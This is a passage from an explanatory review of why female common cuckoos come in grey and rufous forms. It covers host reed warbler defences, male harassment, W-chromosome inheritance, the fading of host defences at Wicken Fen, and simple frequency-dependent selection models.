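The films may not represent the behaviour of the smaller reed warbler, which often hesitates to approach a cuckoo. If a host hesitates, what it has learned about a cuckoo's colour may determine whether it responds at all. In the British decoy experiment, reed warblers responded according to which morph their neighbours had mobbed.

On the other hand, a cuckoo has less to gain from escaping a reed warbler's attack, because the warbler is probably too small to stop a determined female from reaching the nest. If mobbing works by making her give up or by alerting neighbours, nest access is the wrong measure. Better measures would be whether she returns, whether she lays in a neighbouring nest and whether the hosts keep her egg.

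There is little film of reed warblers. *Egg mimicry not the sight of a common cuckoo is the cue* describes a study from 2000 in which Moksnes and colleagues filmed 13 reed warbler nests during laying, though not continuously. That would be far too few nests for comparing the morphs. Moksnes and colleagues suggested that seeing a cuckoo prompted the birds to reject eggs. The later paper concluded that hosts reject eggs according to how well they match their own. If so, a cuckoo's unfamiliar plumage colour would not help its egg survive. The egg experiments at Wicken Fen support Moksnes and colleagues, since reed warblers there rejected more eggs after seeing a cuckoo both at their own nest and at a neighbour's.

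In a 2025 paper, Požgayová and colleagues found that the number of cuckoo visits affected male hosts' later aggression towards a decoy, but not females'. If only males adjust their behaviour to the cuckoos they have met, the advantage of a rare colour may depend on which parent is guarding the nest. A 2026 paper by Večeřová and colleagues examines how the timing of parasitism relates to when hosts attend their nests. Timing may matter more than colour, since every cuckoo that approached an unattended nest in the 2024 films reached it.

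In another 2026 paper, Wang, Večeřová and colleagues concluded that the female cuckoo's bubbling call does not counter the defences of two warbler hosts in Europe and Asia. This conflicts with the experiment at Wicken in which reed warblers kept more foreign eggs after hearing the call. The call's effect, like that of the female's plumage, may therefore depend on the host.

### How common rufous females are

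Koleček and colleagues collected published figures on the proportion of rufous females in different places, including these.

| Place | Birds counted | Rufous females (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wicken Fen, Britain | Females only | Under 1 |
| Po Plain, Italy | 115 cuckoos | 1.8 |
| North-east Slovenia | 103 cuckoos | 6.7 |
| Fürstenfeld, Austria | 27 cuckoos | 11 |
| Northern Bavaria, Germany | 664 cuckoos | 12 |
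| Lužice, Czech Republic | 30 females | 20 |
| Štúrovo, Slovakia | 8 females | 37.5 |
| Finland | 8 females | 50 |
| Apaj, Hungary | 30 females | 60 |

The figures for "cuckoos" are not restricted to females. Males are grey, so if half the birds in those samples were male, the share of females that were rufous would be about twice the figure shown, or nearly a quarter in Bavaria.

The highest figures come from small samples. At Apaj, 18 of 30 females were rufous, so the true share could plausibly lie between 42 and 75 per cent. Merondun and colleagues later took blood from 22 females there, of which 8 were rufous, but they were studying genetics, not taking a census.

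The Czech figure combines the 20 females netted in 2016 and 2017 with an earlier sample. Subtracting the newer birds leaves one rufous female out of ten, so the earlier figure of 90 per cent grey, which researchers have used to interpret decoy experiments at Lužice, seems to come from about ten birds. Still, the difference between Wicken and Apaj is far too large to be due to sampling error.

### Colour passes from mother to daughter

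How fast a favoured morph should spread depends on how females inherit their colour. Birds have two kinds of sex chromosome, Z and W. Males have two Zs and females have one of each, so the W passes only from mother to daughter.

Merondun and colleagues found that a female's colour is associated with variants on her W chromosome. They sequenced the genomes of 14 grey and 8 rufous females from Apaj, where all the cuckoos use great reed warblers as hosts. Sampling a single place and host reduced the risk of mistaking a difference between populations for one between colours. Of about 5.5 million positions at which the birds' DNA varied, just over 13,000 were clearly associated with colour, and 99.8 per cent of those were on the W.

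Outside the W chromosome, the two morphs were almost genetically indistinguishable. On a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1, the genetic difference between them averaged 0.01 on the ordinary chromosomes and 0.63 on the W. The morphs therefore interbreed freely, and a daughter should have her mother's colour whoever her father is.

The study does not identify the gene responsible. Most chromosomes exchange pieces with their partner before an animal passes them on, but nearly all of the W chromosome passes down intact. Any other difference between grey and rufous Ws is therefore inherited along with the one that affects plumage, as is mitochondrial DNA, which chicks also get from their mothers.

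The W chromosome is probably not the only part of the genome involved. Koleček and colleagues found that some male chicks were as rufous as the females, though males have no W and all 37 adult males they caught were grey. So both sexes must be able to grow rufous feathers when young. The W may determine whether a female keeps growing them as an adult, which would fit the suggestion that the rufous morph arose when some females kept their juvenile colour.

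### Why rufous females stay rare in Britain

If rarity is an advantage, a morph that makes up 1 per cent of females should be spreading. With inheritance from mother to daughter, the ratio of rufous to grey females rises by 10 per cent per generation if each rufous female leaves 10 per cent more daughters than each grey one. The rufous share of females would then rise from 1 to 10 per cent in about 25 generations, or 70 years at the 2.76 years per generation that Merondun and colleagues assume. With a 2 per cent advantage, the same rise would take about 330 years.

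Rufous cuckoos show no sign of such a rise in Britain. A 1949 handbook described them as scarce in the British Isles, and they were still under 1 per cent at Wicken in 2012. Moskát and colleagues note that the rufous morph does not seem to be increasing in most tracked populations.

One possible explanation is that rufous females have had too little time to become common. "Scarce" doesn't give a frequency, and if one female in a thousand was rufous in 1949, even a 10 per cent advantage would have left the morph just below 1 per cent by 2012. But this explains only the last few decades, and cuckoos have presumably bred in Britain for thousands of years since the last ice age. At a constant advantage of 1 per cent, rufous females would go from 1 per cent to half the population in about 1,300 years. So either the advantage disappears while they are still rare, or something has recently reduced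 their numbers.

Another reply is that selection is weak. Moskát and colleagues point out that chance events such as colonisation can then determine which morphs a population has, and that even a poorly suited morph may last a long time. Chance matters particularly for a very rare morph. If a single rufous female settles in a stable population of grey ones and her line has a 10 per cent advantage, it still has only about an 18 per cent chance of becoming established, assuming the number of surviving daughters varies randomly among females.

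The 2024 films are compatible with weak selection, since neither morph had a clear advantage at the nest. But if hosts treat the two colours so similarly that chance determines which one a population has, learning from neighbours' alarms does little to explain why both colours exist.

A better reply is that rufous females have some disadvantage that does not depend on their numbers. Let *r* be the share of females that are rufous. Suppose hosts defeat a fraction *k*(1 − *r*) of grey females' laying attempts and *kr* of rufous females' attempts, so that each morph's losses are proportional to how common it is. Suppose rufous females also lose a fraction *c* of their attempts for an unrelated reason. The morphs do equally well when *k*(1 − *r*) = *kr* + *c*, which gives *r* = ½ − *c*/(2*k*).

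If *c* is zero, the morphs end up equally common everywhere. For rufous females to settle at 1 per cent, *c* must be 0.98*k*, which almost cancels the greatest advantage rarity could give. For them to settle at 60 per cent, *c* must be −0.2*k*, so they need a small extra advantage. The model is crude, but it shows that rarity alone cannot explain the morph frequencies at both Wicken and Apaj, so something else must differ between the two places.

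The most obvious possible explanation is that rufous females look less like sparrowhawks. This should disadvantage them most where hosts fear hawks, which would fit the difference in their share between Wicken and the Hungarian and Slovak sites, where there are no sparrowhawks. The Czech site, which has sparrowhawks but a bolder host than Wicken's, has an intermediate share of rufous females.

But a fen in Cambridgeshire and irrigation channels in Hungary differ in many other ways. Moskát and colleagues suggest, for example, that one of the two pigments may be harder for the birds to produce than the other, and that a rufous female may be harder to see at dusk, when some cuckoos lay.

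### Harassment by males

The rarer morph might also benefit because males pay it less attention. Male cuckoos do no parenting and gain from mating as often as possible, whereas a female needs only enough matings to fertilise her eggs. Two or more males often chase a female violently, and she loses time and energy that she could spend watching nests. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Common cuckoo females may escape male sexual harassment by color polymorphism*, argue that pressure from males may be stronger than any from hosts, because all females probably attract males but many never meet a host at the nest.

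They tested the idea on the South Korean island of Jeju, where rufous females are extremely rare. They put a grey and a rufous 3D-printed decoy on perches five metres apart and played female calls from a speaker between them. They recorded each male's behaviour for 20 minutes after his first response. The males never courted the decoys and often tried to copulate with them straight away.

The 33 males visited the two decoys about equally often, the grey one 185 times and the rufous one 192 times. But they tried to copulate with the grey decoy almost twice as often (*P* = 0.036). They also tended to choose it first, both for a visit and for copulation, though neither tendency was significant. In seven control trials with a dove decoy, males tried to copulate only with the cuckoo.

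The evidence for a preference is modest, since only one of the four main comparisons was significant, and not by much. Copulation is the most relevant of the four, though, because it comes closest to the harassment the hypothesis is about. A decoy can't flee or resist, so the number of attempts probably exaggerates what a live female would suffer. Lee and colleagues also did not measure whether harassment reduces the number of eggs a female lays, and the hypothesis depends on this.

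Lee and colleagues argue that the males' preference for grey females counts against the host-based account, because males should prefer rare females if these were better at parasitising hosts. But males could have evolved such a preference only if they had regularly met rufous females, which is doubtful on Jeju. Rufous plumage could help females avoid both recognition by hosts and attention from males.

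Males might be less persistent with rufous females for two reasons. They may learn to recognise mates from the females they meet, and so pursue the common colour more. This would help whichever morph is rarer, much as learning by hosts would. Rufous females may also look like juveniles, which are not worth pursuing. This benefit need not depend on rarity, and by itself it would not preserve both morphs. Lee and colleagues favour the juvenile explanation but accept that males may learn to recognise rufous females as adults when the morph becomes common, in which case both explanations would apply.

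The juvenile explanation also has a weakness, because ignoring rufous birds would not help a male avoid most juveniles. Koleček and colleagues found that most cuckoo chicks were grey or intermediate in colour, and only a minority were strongly rufous. The Korean experiment did not include a juvenile decoy, so it is unclear whether males would have treated one like the rufous female.

If males do learn, they should treat the morphs alike where both are common. Moskát and colleagues tested this at Apaj by playing female cuckoo calls beside a grey or a rufous decoy, or dove calls beside a decoy dove. Males called or approached in 15 of 17 trials with the grey cuckoo, 16 of 18 with the rufous one and 5 of 17 with the dove. Female cuckoos, which defend their laying areas against rivals, responded in 15 trials with the grey cuckoo, 14 with the rufous one and 4 with the dove. Neither sex's responses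 differed significantly between the morphs.

This result matches the prediction but gives it little support. The Korean males also visited both decoys equally, and differed only in how often they tried to copulate with each. No male at Apaj tried to copulate with a decoy, so the experiment could not test for that difference. The calls may also have attracted the birds regardless of the decoy's appearance, since about half of the females in an earlier experiment approached a speaker with no decoy.

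Moskát and colleagues conclude that female colour evolved for a purpose other than signalling to other cuckoos. Their results don't justify this conclusion, because responses at Apaj would also be equal if harassment depended on rarity. The results for females are more informative, since they give no sign that rivals treat a rufous female as subordinate or less of a threat. Such treatment was one possible cause of the constant disadvantage that would explain why rufous females are rare elsewhere.

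Harassment does not explain why rufous females are scarce in Britain and Korea either. If males harass rare females less, rufous females should be spreading there for that reason too. Lee and colleagues propose that looking like a juvenile has a fixed disadvantage, which the benefit of avoiding harassment outweighs only where harassment is intense. They suggest that harassment may be worse where cuckoos are dense, where males outnumber females, or in open habitat such as reedbeds. Each of these could vary from place to place, but Wicken is a reedbed and has almost no rufous females.

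### Two colours older than the species

Genomes can show whether both colours have persisted for longer than expected by chance. The oriental cuckoo (*Cuculus optatus*), the common cuckoo's sister species, also has grey and rufous females. Merondun and colleagues compared the W chromosomes of 14 oriental females with those of common cuckoos from Hungary and elsewhere. The birds grouped by species on their ordinary chromosomes but by colour on the W, so a rufous common cuckoo's W is more closely related to a rufous oriental cuckoo's than to a grey common cuckoo's.

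The simplest explanation is that an ancestral species already had both grey and rufous females and passed both on to its descendants. Merondun and colleagues estimate from the ordinary chromosomes that the two species separated about 140,000 years ago. The grey and rufous W chromosomes have diverged about nine times as much as the two species, after adjustment for the W's different mutation rate, which puts the split between the colour lineages at roughly 1 to 1.5 million years ago. These dates depend on the assumed mutation rates and generation time, but the grouping by colour is itself good evidence that the lineages are older than the species.

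Balancing selection keeps two or more forms in a population, and negative frequency-dependent selection is one kind. A polymorphism that arose before a species split and still persists is a common sign of balancing selection. But two old lineages can also survive by chance, especially when the species are young, and many stretches of the cuckoos' ordinary chromosomes do have a history that does not match the split between species.

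Old W lineages are less likely than those of ordinary chromosomes to have survived by chance, because a breeding pair carries only one W but four copies of each ordinary chromosome. Merondun and colleagues examined 173,231 stretches of the ordinary chromosomes and found none with a history that mostly matched plumage colour. They also found little evidence of more recent interbreeding that could have carried a colour from one species to the other.

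The frequencies of genetic variants are another clue. A population that has grown usually has an excess of rare variants, and the cuckoos' ordinary chromosomes show one. The W chromosome instead has an excess of variants at intermediate frequencies, as expected if selection had preserved two old lineages. Merondun and colleagues call this suggestive, since population structure or selection on some other feature of the W could have the same effect.

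Egg colour is one such feature. It also seems to pass down the maternal line, and hosts reject eggs that look wrong. Selection on eggs could have helped preserve several old maternal lineages, with plumage colour carried along on the same chromosome. Plumage may therefore not explain the whole genetic pattern, although egg colour alone would not explain why the W lineages divide so neatly into grey and rufous in both species.

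If selection on plumage is responsible, we can't tell from the genomes whether it came from hosts, males or something else. But the colours are very old, which makes it less likely that rufous females arose recently by chance and are now disappearing.

It is also compatible with the scarcity of rufous females in Britain, because a species can keep both colours for a million years even if some populations lose one. Rufous females might disappear from one region, survive in another and later recolonise the first.

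### Laying success at different frequencies

Researchers still need to measure how many eggs each morph lays successfully as its share of the local population changes. Nest access at one site is a poor substitute, partly because a cuckoo can touch a nest without laying in it. Also, if the morphs are equally successful at one frequency, this may mean either that their proportions have stabilised or that rarity never affected success.

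The link with the W chromosome could make the measurement easier, because a female chick's W should show whether her mother was grey or rufous, even if nobody saw the egg being laid. Researchers could sample cuckoo chicks at sites with different mixes and compare each morph's share of the chicks with its share of the adult females. If rarity helps, rufous females should have more than their share of chicks where they are well below their settled level, and less where they are above it. Somewhere like north-east Slovenia may be the best place to look, because at Wicken researchers might have to catch a hundred females to find a single rufous one. Following one population as its mix changes would be better still, since it would avoid comparing places with different hosts and hawks.

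Filming the same nests would help identify the cause. If hosts are responsible, a female of the rare morph should succeed on a larger share of her visits than a common one when warblers are present, but not when they are away. If males are responsible, she should make more visits or lay over a longer season, but be no more likely to succeed on each visit.

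## How fast defences fade and return when cuckoos become rare

A rare cuckoo morph benefits from its rarity only while hosts keep attacking the common one. If both morphs become scarce, warblers have fewer chances to learn about either, and mobbing brings little benefit to offset the risk of approaching a hawk. Cuckoos have become scarce at Wicken Fen since Davies and colleagues began work there, so researchers can see how quickly a host lowers its defences. How quickly those defences would return is harder to find out, because cuckoo numbers would first have to recover.

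### Wicken Fen from 1985 to 2012

Thorogood and Davies found that cuckoos laid in 24 per cent of reed warbler nests at Wicken in 1985 and in 1 per cent in 2012. The number of warblers barely changed, so parasitism fell because there were fewer female cuckoos. The 2012 figure may be a low point, since IFLScience reports a rate of about 5 per cent for the 2013 and 2014 seasons. The warblers' defences weakened as cuckoos declined, so they are unlikely to have driven the cuckoos away.

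The Wicken team put cuckoo decoys at nests in 13 of those years and added a model cuckoo egg to nests in three periods. Some of the model eggs were plain blue or pale grey with brown speckles, unlike a warbler's egg, and others matched it well.

| Response | 1985–1986 | 1997 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobbed a cuckoo decoy | 51 of 53 (96%) | – | 38% |
| Rejected an unlike egg | 31 of 42 (74%) | 32 of 126 (25%) | 11 of 59 (19%) |
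| Rejected a well-matched egg | 1 of 25 (4%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Rejected a well-matched egg after seeing a cuckoo decoy | 9 of 23 (39%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The paper's abstract gives different percentages, with mobbing falling from 90 to 38 per cent and rejection of unlike eggs from 61 to 11 per cent. They probably differ because they come from trend lines fitted to all the years. The table uses the counts wherever the paper gives them. The 38 per cent appears only in the abstract, but the results also show that by 2012 fewer than half of pairs mobbed.

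Warblers lost most of their readiness to reject eggs unlike their own in the first 12 years. Cuckoos kept declining after 1997, but the further drop in rejection could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.31).

By 1997, seeing a cuckoo at the nest no longer clearly made the warblers more likely to reject well-matched eggs either. In the later egg experiment, however, a second warning from the neighbours could still trigger this response.

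### Weaker against cuckoos but not against other enemies

Thorogood and Davies used responses to jays, which take eggs and chicks, to test whether the warblers had become more timid or less able to spare the energy for defending a nest. Either change should have reduced mobbing of jays as well as cuckoos, but 6 of 12 pairs mobbed a stuffed jay in 1987–1988 and 5 of 13 did so in 2002.

Warblers mobbed sparrowhawks about as often in 2006–2008 (6 of 24 pairs) as in 1987–1988 (3 of 11 pairs). This helps to rule out the possibility that they mobbed cuckoos less because they had grown more afraid of hawks, which cuckoos resemble.

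Samples this small can hide a moderate change, and the last jay trials were ten years before the end of the series. The team switched from stuffed cuckoos to wooden ones in 2009, but this probably had little effect, since warblers respond similarly to both. The fall in mobbing is also very large, and rejection of unlike eggs, which doesn't involve decoys, fell too.

### Flexible behaviour or genetic change

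Hosts should defend themselves less when cuckoos are rare, because mistakes then do more harm than the parasites. In *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, Lindholm (1999) calculated how often a pair could throw out one of its own eggs by mistake before it would do better to accept every egg. For clutches of four eggs, the limit is a mistake in about one clutch in 190 at 1 per cent parasitism, and in one clutch in six at 24 per cent.

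The decline could still have happened in two ways. Warblers might inherit a fixed tendency to defend or not, with defenders leaving fewer young once cuckoos were scarce. Or most warblers might defend or not depending on the risk they perceive.

Thorogood and Davies favour flexible behaviour to explain the decline in egg rejection, partly because an earlier analysis with a genetic model found that the decline was too fast for selection alone. A rough calculation supports this. Davies's figures imply that accepters do 11 per cent better than rejecters in nests without a cuckoo. If a little under half of adults survive each year, this advantage is about 6 per cent a year. Even if cuckoos had vanished in 1985 and young birds inherited their parents' behaviour exactly, 12 years of selection would have cut the share of rejecters from 74 per cent to just under 60 per cent, whereas the actual share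 fell to 25 per cent.

Immigrants could change a population faster than this. Young reed warblers in Britain settle an average of nearly 50 km from where they hatched. But Lindholm points out that so much movement makes it hard for neighbouring populations to become genetically different, even though British warblers reject model eggs more often where cuckoos are more common.

For Thorogood and Davies, the more convincing evidence is that warblers can change this much within a single season. In 1985–1986, the sight of a cuckoo raised rejection of well-matched eggs by 35 percentage points. About 30 per cent more pairs mob after watching their neighbours do so. Thorogood and Davies call this similar to the change over the years, though the long-term fall in mobbing was larger.

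They also tested whether each pair's defences varied with the level of parasitism when the pair was laying. The odds that a pair would mob, or would reject an unlike egg, roughly doubled with each rise of 10 percentage points in parasitism. Rejection rates elsewhere in Europe rise with parasitism along nearly the same slope. The nest comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the variation in risk was between the 1980s and later years, and anything else that changed over those decades could produce the same pattern. Within 1985–1986 alone, egg rejection also rose with parasitism, but not significantly (*P* = 0.11). They could not test mobbing within those years because only two pairs had failed to mob.

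At 50 per cent annual survival, only about one in 4,000 of the warblers alive in 1985 would have survived to 1997. The birds that accepted odd eggs in 1997 were therefore almost all different birds, which had started breeding when cuckoos were scarcer. So although the behaviour is flexible, the change did not come mainly from the same birds gradually lowering their defences. Some of the 1997 birds may have recognised cuckoos but judged the risk to be low. Others, as Thorogood and Davies suggest, may never have learned that cuckoos were a threat.

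A warbler that recognises cuckoos but no longer treats them as a threat needs only a sign that one is nearby to resume its defences, but a warbler that never learned to recognise them must first learn from a neighbour. Each year that cuckoos stay away, fewer neighbours can teach it.

### No relaxation within a season

If warblers matched their defences closely to the current risk, they should relax them towards the end of the summer, when cuckoos stop laying. At Wicken, warblers became less likely to reject eggs that looked unlike their own as the season went on, but they mobbed as readily at the end as at the beginning. Tolman and colleagues list four earlier reed warbler studies that took the date into account. Mobbing declined over the season in only one of them, in the Czech Republic, where parasitism did not decline.

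Tolman and colleagues' own results do not support the idea that warblers defend late broods harder, hiding a response to the falling risk of parasitism. If so, mobbing should have increased through the season in Finland, where there was no falling risk to cancel out the increase. It showed no clear change with date there or at a parasitised site in northern Italy. Warblers mobbed a cuckoo decoy at 37 of 120 Finnish nests (31 per cent) and 81 of 103 Italian ones (79 per cent).

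Mobbing at Wicken fell over the decades as cuckoos declined, but reed warblers don't seem to reduce it within a single summer. One possible reason is that mobbing depends mainly on whether a bird has learned to fear cuckoos, and it does not unlearn this in two months. Egg rejection does drop over the season, and this may be because it depends more on recent signs of a cuckoo. But age could also explain the drop, since older warblers tend to nest earlier and know their own eggs better.

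Differences in scoring explain part of the gap between Finland and Italy. A Finnish pair had to give at least 20 rasps and bill snaps to count as mobbing, while in Italy any rasp or snap was enough. Yet under these same criteria, warblers mobbed a magpie at 23 per cent of nests in each country. As with the jays at Wicken, the birds seem to differ in how they treat cuckoos rather than in how fiercely they defend their nests generally.

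### Trying to switch a defence back on

In the 1990s, Lindholm tested whether simulating cuckoos would strengthen the defences of warblers at Llangorse Lake in Wales, where none of 329 nests had held a cuckoo egg. She showed pairs a stuffed cuckoo at the nest and then added a speckled model egg, but they rejected the egg no more often than pairs that had seen no cuckoo. She also set up a stuffed cuckoo in the reeds for several hours a day from the start of the season, with speakers playing cuckoo calls, but this had no effect either.

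The Welsh birds, at Llangorse, could still recognise an odd egg but would not go to much trouble to get rid of it. Some pecked at the model egg up to 100 times in half an hour, gripping the reeds for leverage, and then often incubated it, whereas Wicken birds that pecked at a model egg went on to reject it. When Lindholm painted one of a pair's own eggs brown, which left it easy to break, the Llangorse birds rejected it about as often as Wicken birds did.

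Lindholm's birds saw stuffed cuckoos but did not see neighbours attacking one. *Relaxed selection diminishes social memory and expression of host defenses against cuckoos* (2026) describes a test of whether seeing such attacks would work better. The researchers studied reed warblers in Finland and Sicily, which have lived without parasitism for different lengths of time, from about 100 to 1,000 years. The Finnish population probably separated more recently, since it is at the northern edge of the species' range. Pairs saw a cuckoo decoy at their own nest before and after receiving social information about either a cuckoo or a control, which was a magpie in Finland and a teal in Sicily.

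The researchers expected to find a hidden defence, in which a warbler that ignored a cuckoo might still be able to mob one and might start after seeing others do it. They use "social memory" for the idea that a population may quickly recover a fading defence because its members learn from one another.

Social information had much less effect than the researchers had predicted. It increased mobbing only among birds that had already mobbed the decoy, and only in the more recently separated population. In 56 trials in Finland, it had no effect on egg rejection, which was rare or absent anyway. At sites with cuckoos, similar methods provoke mobbing and increase egg rejection tenfold.

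The result from the longer-separated population is less certain. If that population is the Sicilian one, the result is based on 80 presentations, compared with 166 in Finland. If few birds mobbed to begin with, there were also few whose mobbing could increase. The different controls further complicate the comparison. Magpies raid nests, so an alarm over one may have left Finnish pairs more wary and made the cuckoo treatment look less effective than it was.

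### Why neighbours may not be enough

In the Finnish and Sicilian trials, social information strengthened a defence that a bird still showed but did not restore one that was missing. Recovery therefore depends heavily on how many birds still mob. Suppose the pairs that mob are scattered at random along a ditch, and each pair has one neighbour on either side. If 38 per cent of pairs mob, as at Wicken in 2012, then 62 per cent of pairs have at least one neighbour that mobs. If only 5 per cent mob, about 10 per cent do. If only pairs that already mob can respond to a neighbour's alarm, the share that can benefit is about 24 per cent in the first case and about half of one per cent in the second.

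Thorogood and Davies were more hopeful about Wicken. Warblers there differ in age and in how often they have met cuckoos, and the experienced ones could help "reignite" defences if cuckoos returned. This is plausible while more than a third of pairs still mob. In Finland, the neighbours are also further apart. Tolman and colleagues found that the median distance from a nest to the nearest other nest was 49 to 57 m, depending on the year, whereas at Wicken alarms attracted warblers from up to 40 m away. Only 14 per cent of the ringed Finnish adults came back the next year, so much of what a reedbed's warblers learn in one summer may be gone by the next.

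Some hosts can acquire an entirely new defence through social learning, as young superb fairy-wrens did. But cuckoos still parasitise fairy-wrens, so selection should maintain their readiness to learn, and attacking a bronze-cuckoo carries little risk. A reed warbler that has never mobbed a cuckoo may need more than one demonstration before it risks doing so.

### Hosts that still mob but no longer discriminate

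The Australian reed warbler seems to have lost a different part of its defence, the ability to tell cuckoos from harmless birds. It has no regular parasite today, but it rejects foreign eggs so accurately that it was probably once a host. For *The ghosts of parasitism past*, Chaumont, Langmore and Welbergen placed 3D-printed models of five cuckoo species and one harmless species, the peaceful dove, at 35 nests near Sydney, one at a time. The warblers mobbed the models in 51 per cent of 183 trials and showed some form of defence in 94 per cent. They did not distinguish between the cuckoo species, and they were just as aggressive to the dove.

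The warblers' response to the dove makes it doubtful that they are defending themselves against cuckoos in particular. The researchers argue that sitting tight on the eggs could only have evolved as a defence against parasites, since a bird that sat still in front of a predator would risk being eaten. But the warblers did this no more for cuckoos than for the dove. They also mobbed more as the trials went on, so repeated exposure to large models may have made them hostile to everything and hidden some real discrimination. The evidence from eggs is clearer, because all five artificial eggs that the researchers added were gone within two days and the warblers threw out none of their own.

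Lawson and colleagues studied whiteheads on Tiritiri Matangi, a New Zealand island without the cuckoo that parasitises the species elsewhere in the country. The island birds gave alarm calls at a model cuckoo about as often as at an owl, and more often than at a harmless control. Lawson and colleagues suggest that the birds still treat the cuckoo as an enemy but have lost their specific response to a parasite.

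A host in this condition already attacks intruders, so learning from neighbours would only have to restore its ability to tell which ones are worth attacking. That may be easier than restoring the willingness to attack. *The ghosts of parasitism past* notes that apparently nobody has tried to teach a former host to mob its old parasite.

### What differences between places cannot prove

How much defence a host retains does not depend consistently on how long ago parasitism ended. Several European hosts introduced to New Zealand about 130 years ago now show little aggression towards cuckoo decoys. Red-backed shrikes still mob cuckoos where cuckoos no longer parasitise them, and Australian reed warblers still reject foreign eggs, though they may have gone unparasitised for far longer than the New Zealand birds. The number of years may matter less than how much a defence harms the bird using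 it and whether the bird also needs it against other enemies.

Finland and Sicily differ in climate, in the other animals that threaten nests and in the ancestry of their warblers, as well as in how long ago cuckoos last parasitised those warblers. Any of these differences could explain why social information worked in only one population. The founders of a population may also have had weak defences when they arrived, in which case the defences haven't faded. Even if defences did fade in both places, the comparison can't show whether the birds lost an inherited readiness to learn or only lack practice.

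To help separate the effects of inheritance and local experience, Lindholm released 35 Wicken warblers at Llangorse early in the season, but she found only five again. Two of them, both males with local mates, had nests that she could test, and both pairs accepted a model egg. This fits the idea that warblers adjust to their surroundings, but it is very weak evidence. By 1997 three-quarters of pairs at Wicken accepted eggs unlike their own, so two acceptances would not have been unusual there either.

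Lindholm's simulations suggest why British warblers, at least, should keep their defences flexible. She modelled cuckoo populations, each founded by one female at an isolated reedbed, and half died out within five years. Warblers at such a site would face cuckoos for a few years at a time, with unpredictable gaps, and would do best to raise and lower their defences as cuckoos come and go. The Finnish and Sicilian results suggest that this flexibility may weaken if cuckoos are absent for a century or more.

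### Fewer cuckoos and the rarer morph

When hosts mob less, a rare colour benefits a cuckoo less. In the simple model where rufous females also have a fixed disadvantage, their share settles at ½ − *c*/(2*k*), where *k* measures how strongly hosts act against a familiar morph and *c* is the disadvantage. If *c* is 0.3*k*, rufous females make up 35 per cent. If *k* then declines in proportion to mobbing at Wicken, which fell from 96 to 38, and *c* stays the same, their share drops to about 12 per cent. A general decline in cuckoos could therefore reduce the rarer morph's share further.

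This depends on what causes the disadvantage. If rufous females suffer because they look less like hawks and so provoke more attacks, *c* should shrink along with *k*, and their share need not change. Rufous females were scarce in Britain long before 1985, so the decline since then cannot be the original reason for their scarcity.

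## Models of learned recognition against a varying parasite

The simple model of a rare colour's advantage assumes that warblers learn about each morph separately. The British experiment supports this assumption, but its sample may have been too small to detect some generalisation from one morph to the other. The model below is not a published result and uses invented numbers to illustrate how much a little generalisation would matter.

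### Two morphs and a partial lesson

Suppose hosts mob a morph with probability *b* + *k*(*f* + *g*(1 − *f*)). Here *f* is the morph's share of the local cuckoos, and *b* is the probability that hosts mob it without having learned anything. Learning can add at most *k* to this probability, and alarms from neighbours would make *k* larger. Generalisation, *g*, runs from 0, when learning about one morph has no effect on how hosts treat the other, to 1, when it applies equally to both.

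Let *x* be the share of females that are grey, and let *d* be the amount by which the rufous baseline exceeds the grey one. Learning adds *k*(*x* + *g*(1 − *x*)) to the mobbing of grey females and *k*(1 − *x* + *gx*) to that of rufous females, a difference of *k*(1 − *g*)(2*x* − 1). The morphs do equally well when this difference equals *d*, which gives

*x* = ½ + *d*/(2*k*(1 − *g*)).

This mix is stable, because if grey females exceed this share, hosts mob them more than rufous ones and they become less common again.

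With baselines of 0.3 for grey and 0.4 for rufous, and *k* at 0.5, 60 per cent of females end up grey if hosts do not generalise. The figure rises to 70 per cent when *g* is 0.5, and grey takes over completely when *g* is 0.8. At that point being rare gives a rufous female no advantage, because hosts mob even the last one with probability 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 and mob grey females no more often.

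Generalisation therefore has the same effect on the mix as weaker learning, since only the product *k*(1 − *g*) matters. This makes the scarcity of rufous females in Britain easier to explain. If *g* is 0.8, a fixed disadvantage of about 0.2*k* is enough to keep them at 1 per cent, compared with 0.98*k* without generalisation. But generalisation that strong is hard to reconcile with the British experiment.

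### Jays hunting digital moths

Most experiments on apostatic selection involve predators hunting camouflaged prey. A predator that has recently found several prey of one kind tends to look for their features and miss prey that look different, which is called hunting by search image. In *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, Bond and Kamil (2002) tested whether this way of hunting could generate new variety as well as preserve existing forms.

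Bond and Kamil had four captive blue jays search computer screens for digital moths, which were small grey triangles on a speckled background. The jays got a food pellet for each moth they pecked. Moths that the jays overlooked were 2.5 times as likely to breed as the average moth they found. A program combined the parents' virtual genes, added mutations and produced the next day's 200 moths. The experiment ran for 100 generations in each of three lineages, all starting from the same fairly uniform population.

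The moths became harder to find, and their diversity rose from 0.27 to 0.53 on the researchers' scale. Diversity also rose in simulated lineages that no jay had hunted, so the comparison with these controls matters more than the rise. All three hunted lineages ended up more diverse than controls in which selection favoured camouflage regardless of rarity, but only two were more diverse than controls with no selection. The experiment is good evidence that predators can promote diversity, though the strength of the effect varied between lineages.

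The jays were more likely to miss a well-hidden moth if it looked unlike the last one they had found. With moths that were easier to see, this made no significant difference. That limits the comparison with cuckoos, because a cuckoo on the rim of a nest is in plain view and the warbler only has to recognise her. Rare plumage could still help a cuckoo if hosts learn from few encounters, but the jay results can't be used to estimate how much.

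In an earlier experiment with fixed types of moth, the jays' hunting kept three forms in a stable balance. A fourth form, about as hard to find as the others, persisted alongside them. Another new form was so hard to find that it drove all the rest to extinction. In the model, one form likewise eliminates the others when its baseline is lower than theirs by at least *k*(1 − *g*), because it then does better even when every other form is rare.

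The jays' accuracy also rose and fell roughly every ten generations, probably because they kept looking for features after the moths carrying them had become scarce. The model leaves out this delay. If hosts remember an old mix of cuckoos, the real mix may swing around its balance point, and a single count of morphs could be taken when the mix is at either extreme.

Predation by wild birds favours rare forms less consistently than predation by captive jays. *Frequency-dependent selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders* (2009) reviews earlier studies in which birds took a disproportionate number of the common form of coloured pastry or snail shell. In some of those studies, however, the preference reversed when prey were very dense, and the common form did better. The paper concludes that the advantage of rarity is not entirely general.

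### When the victim does the learning

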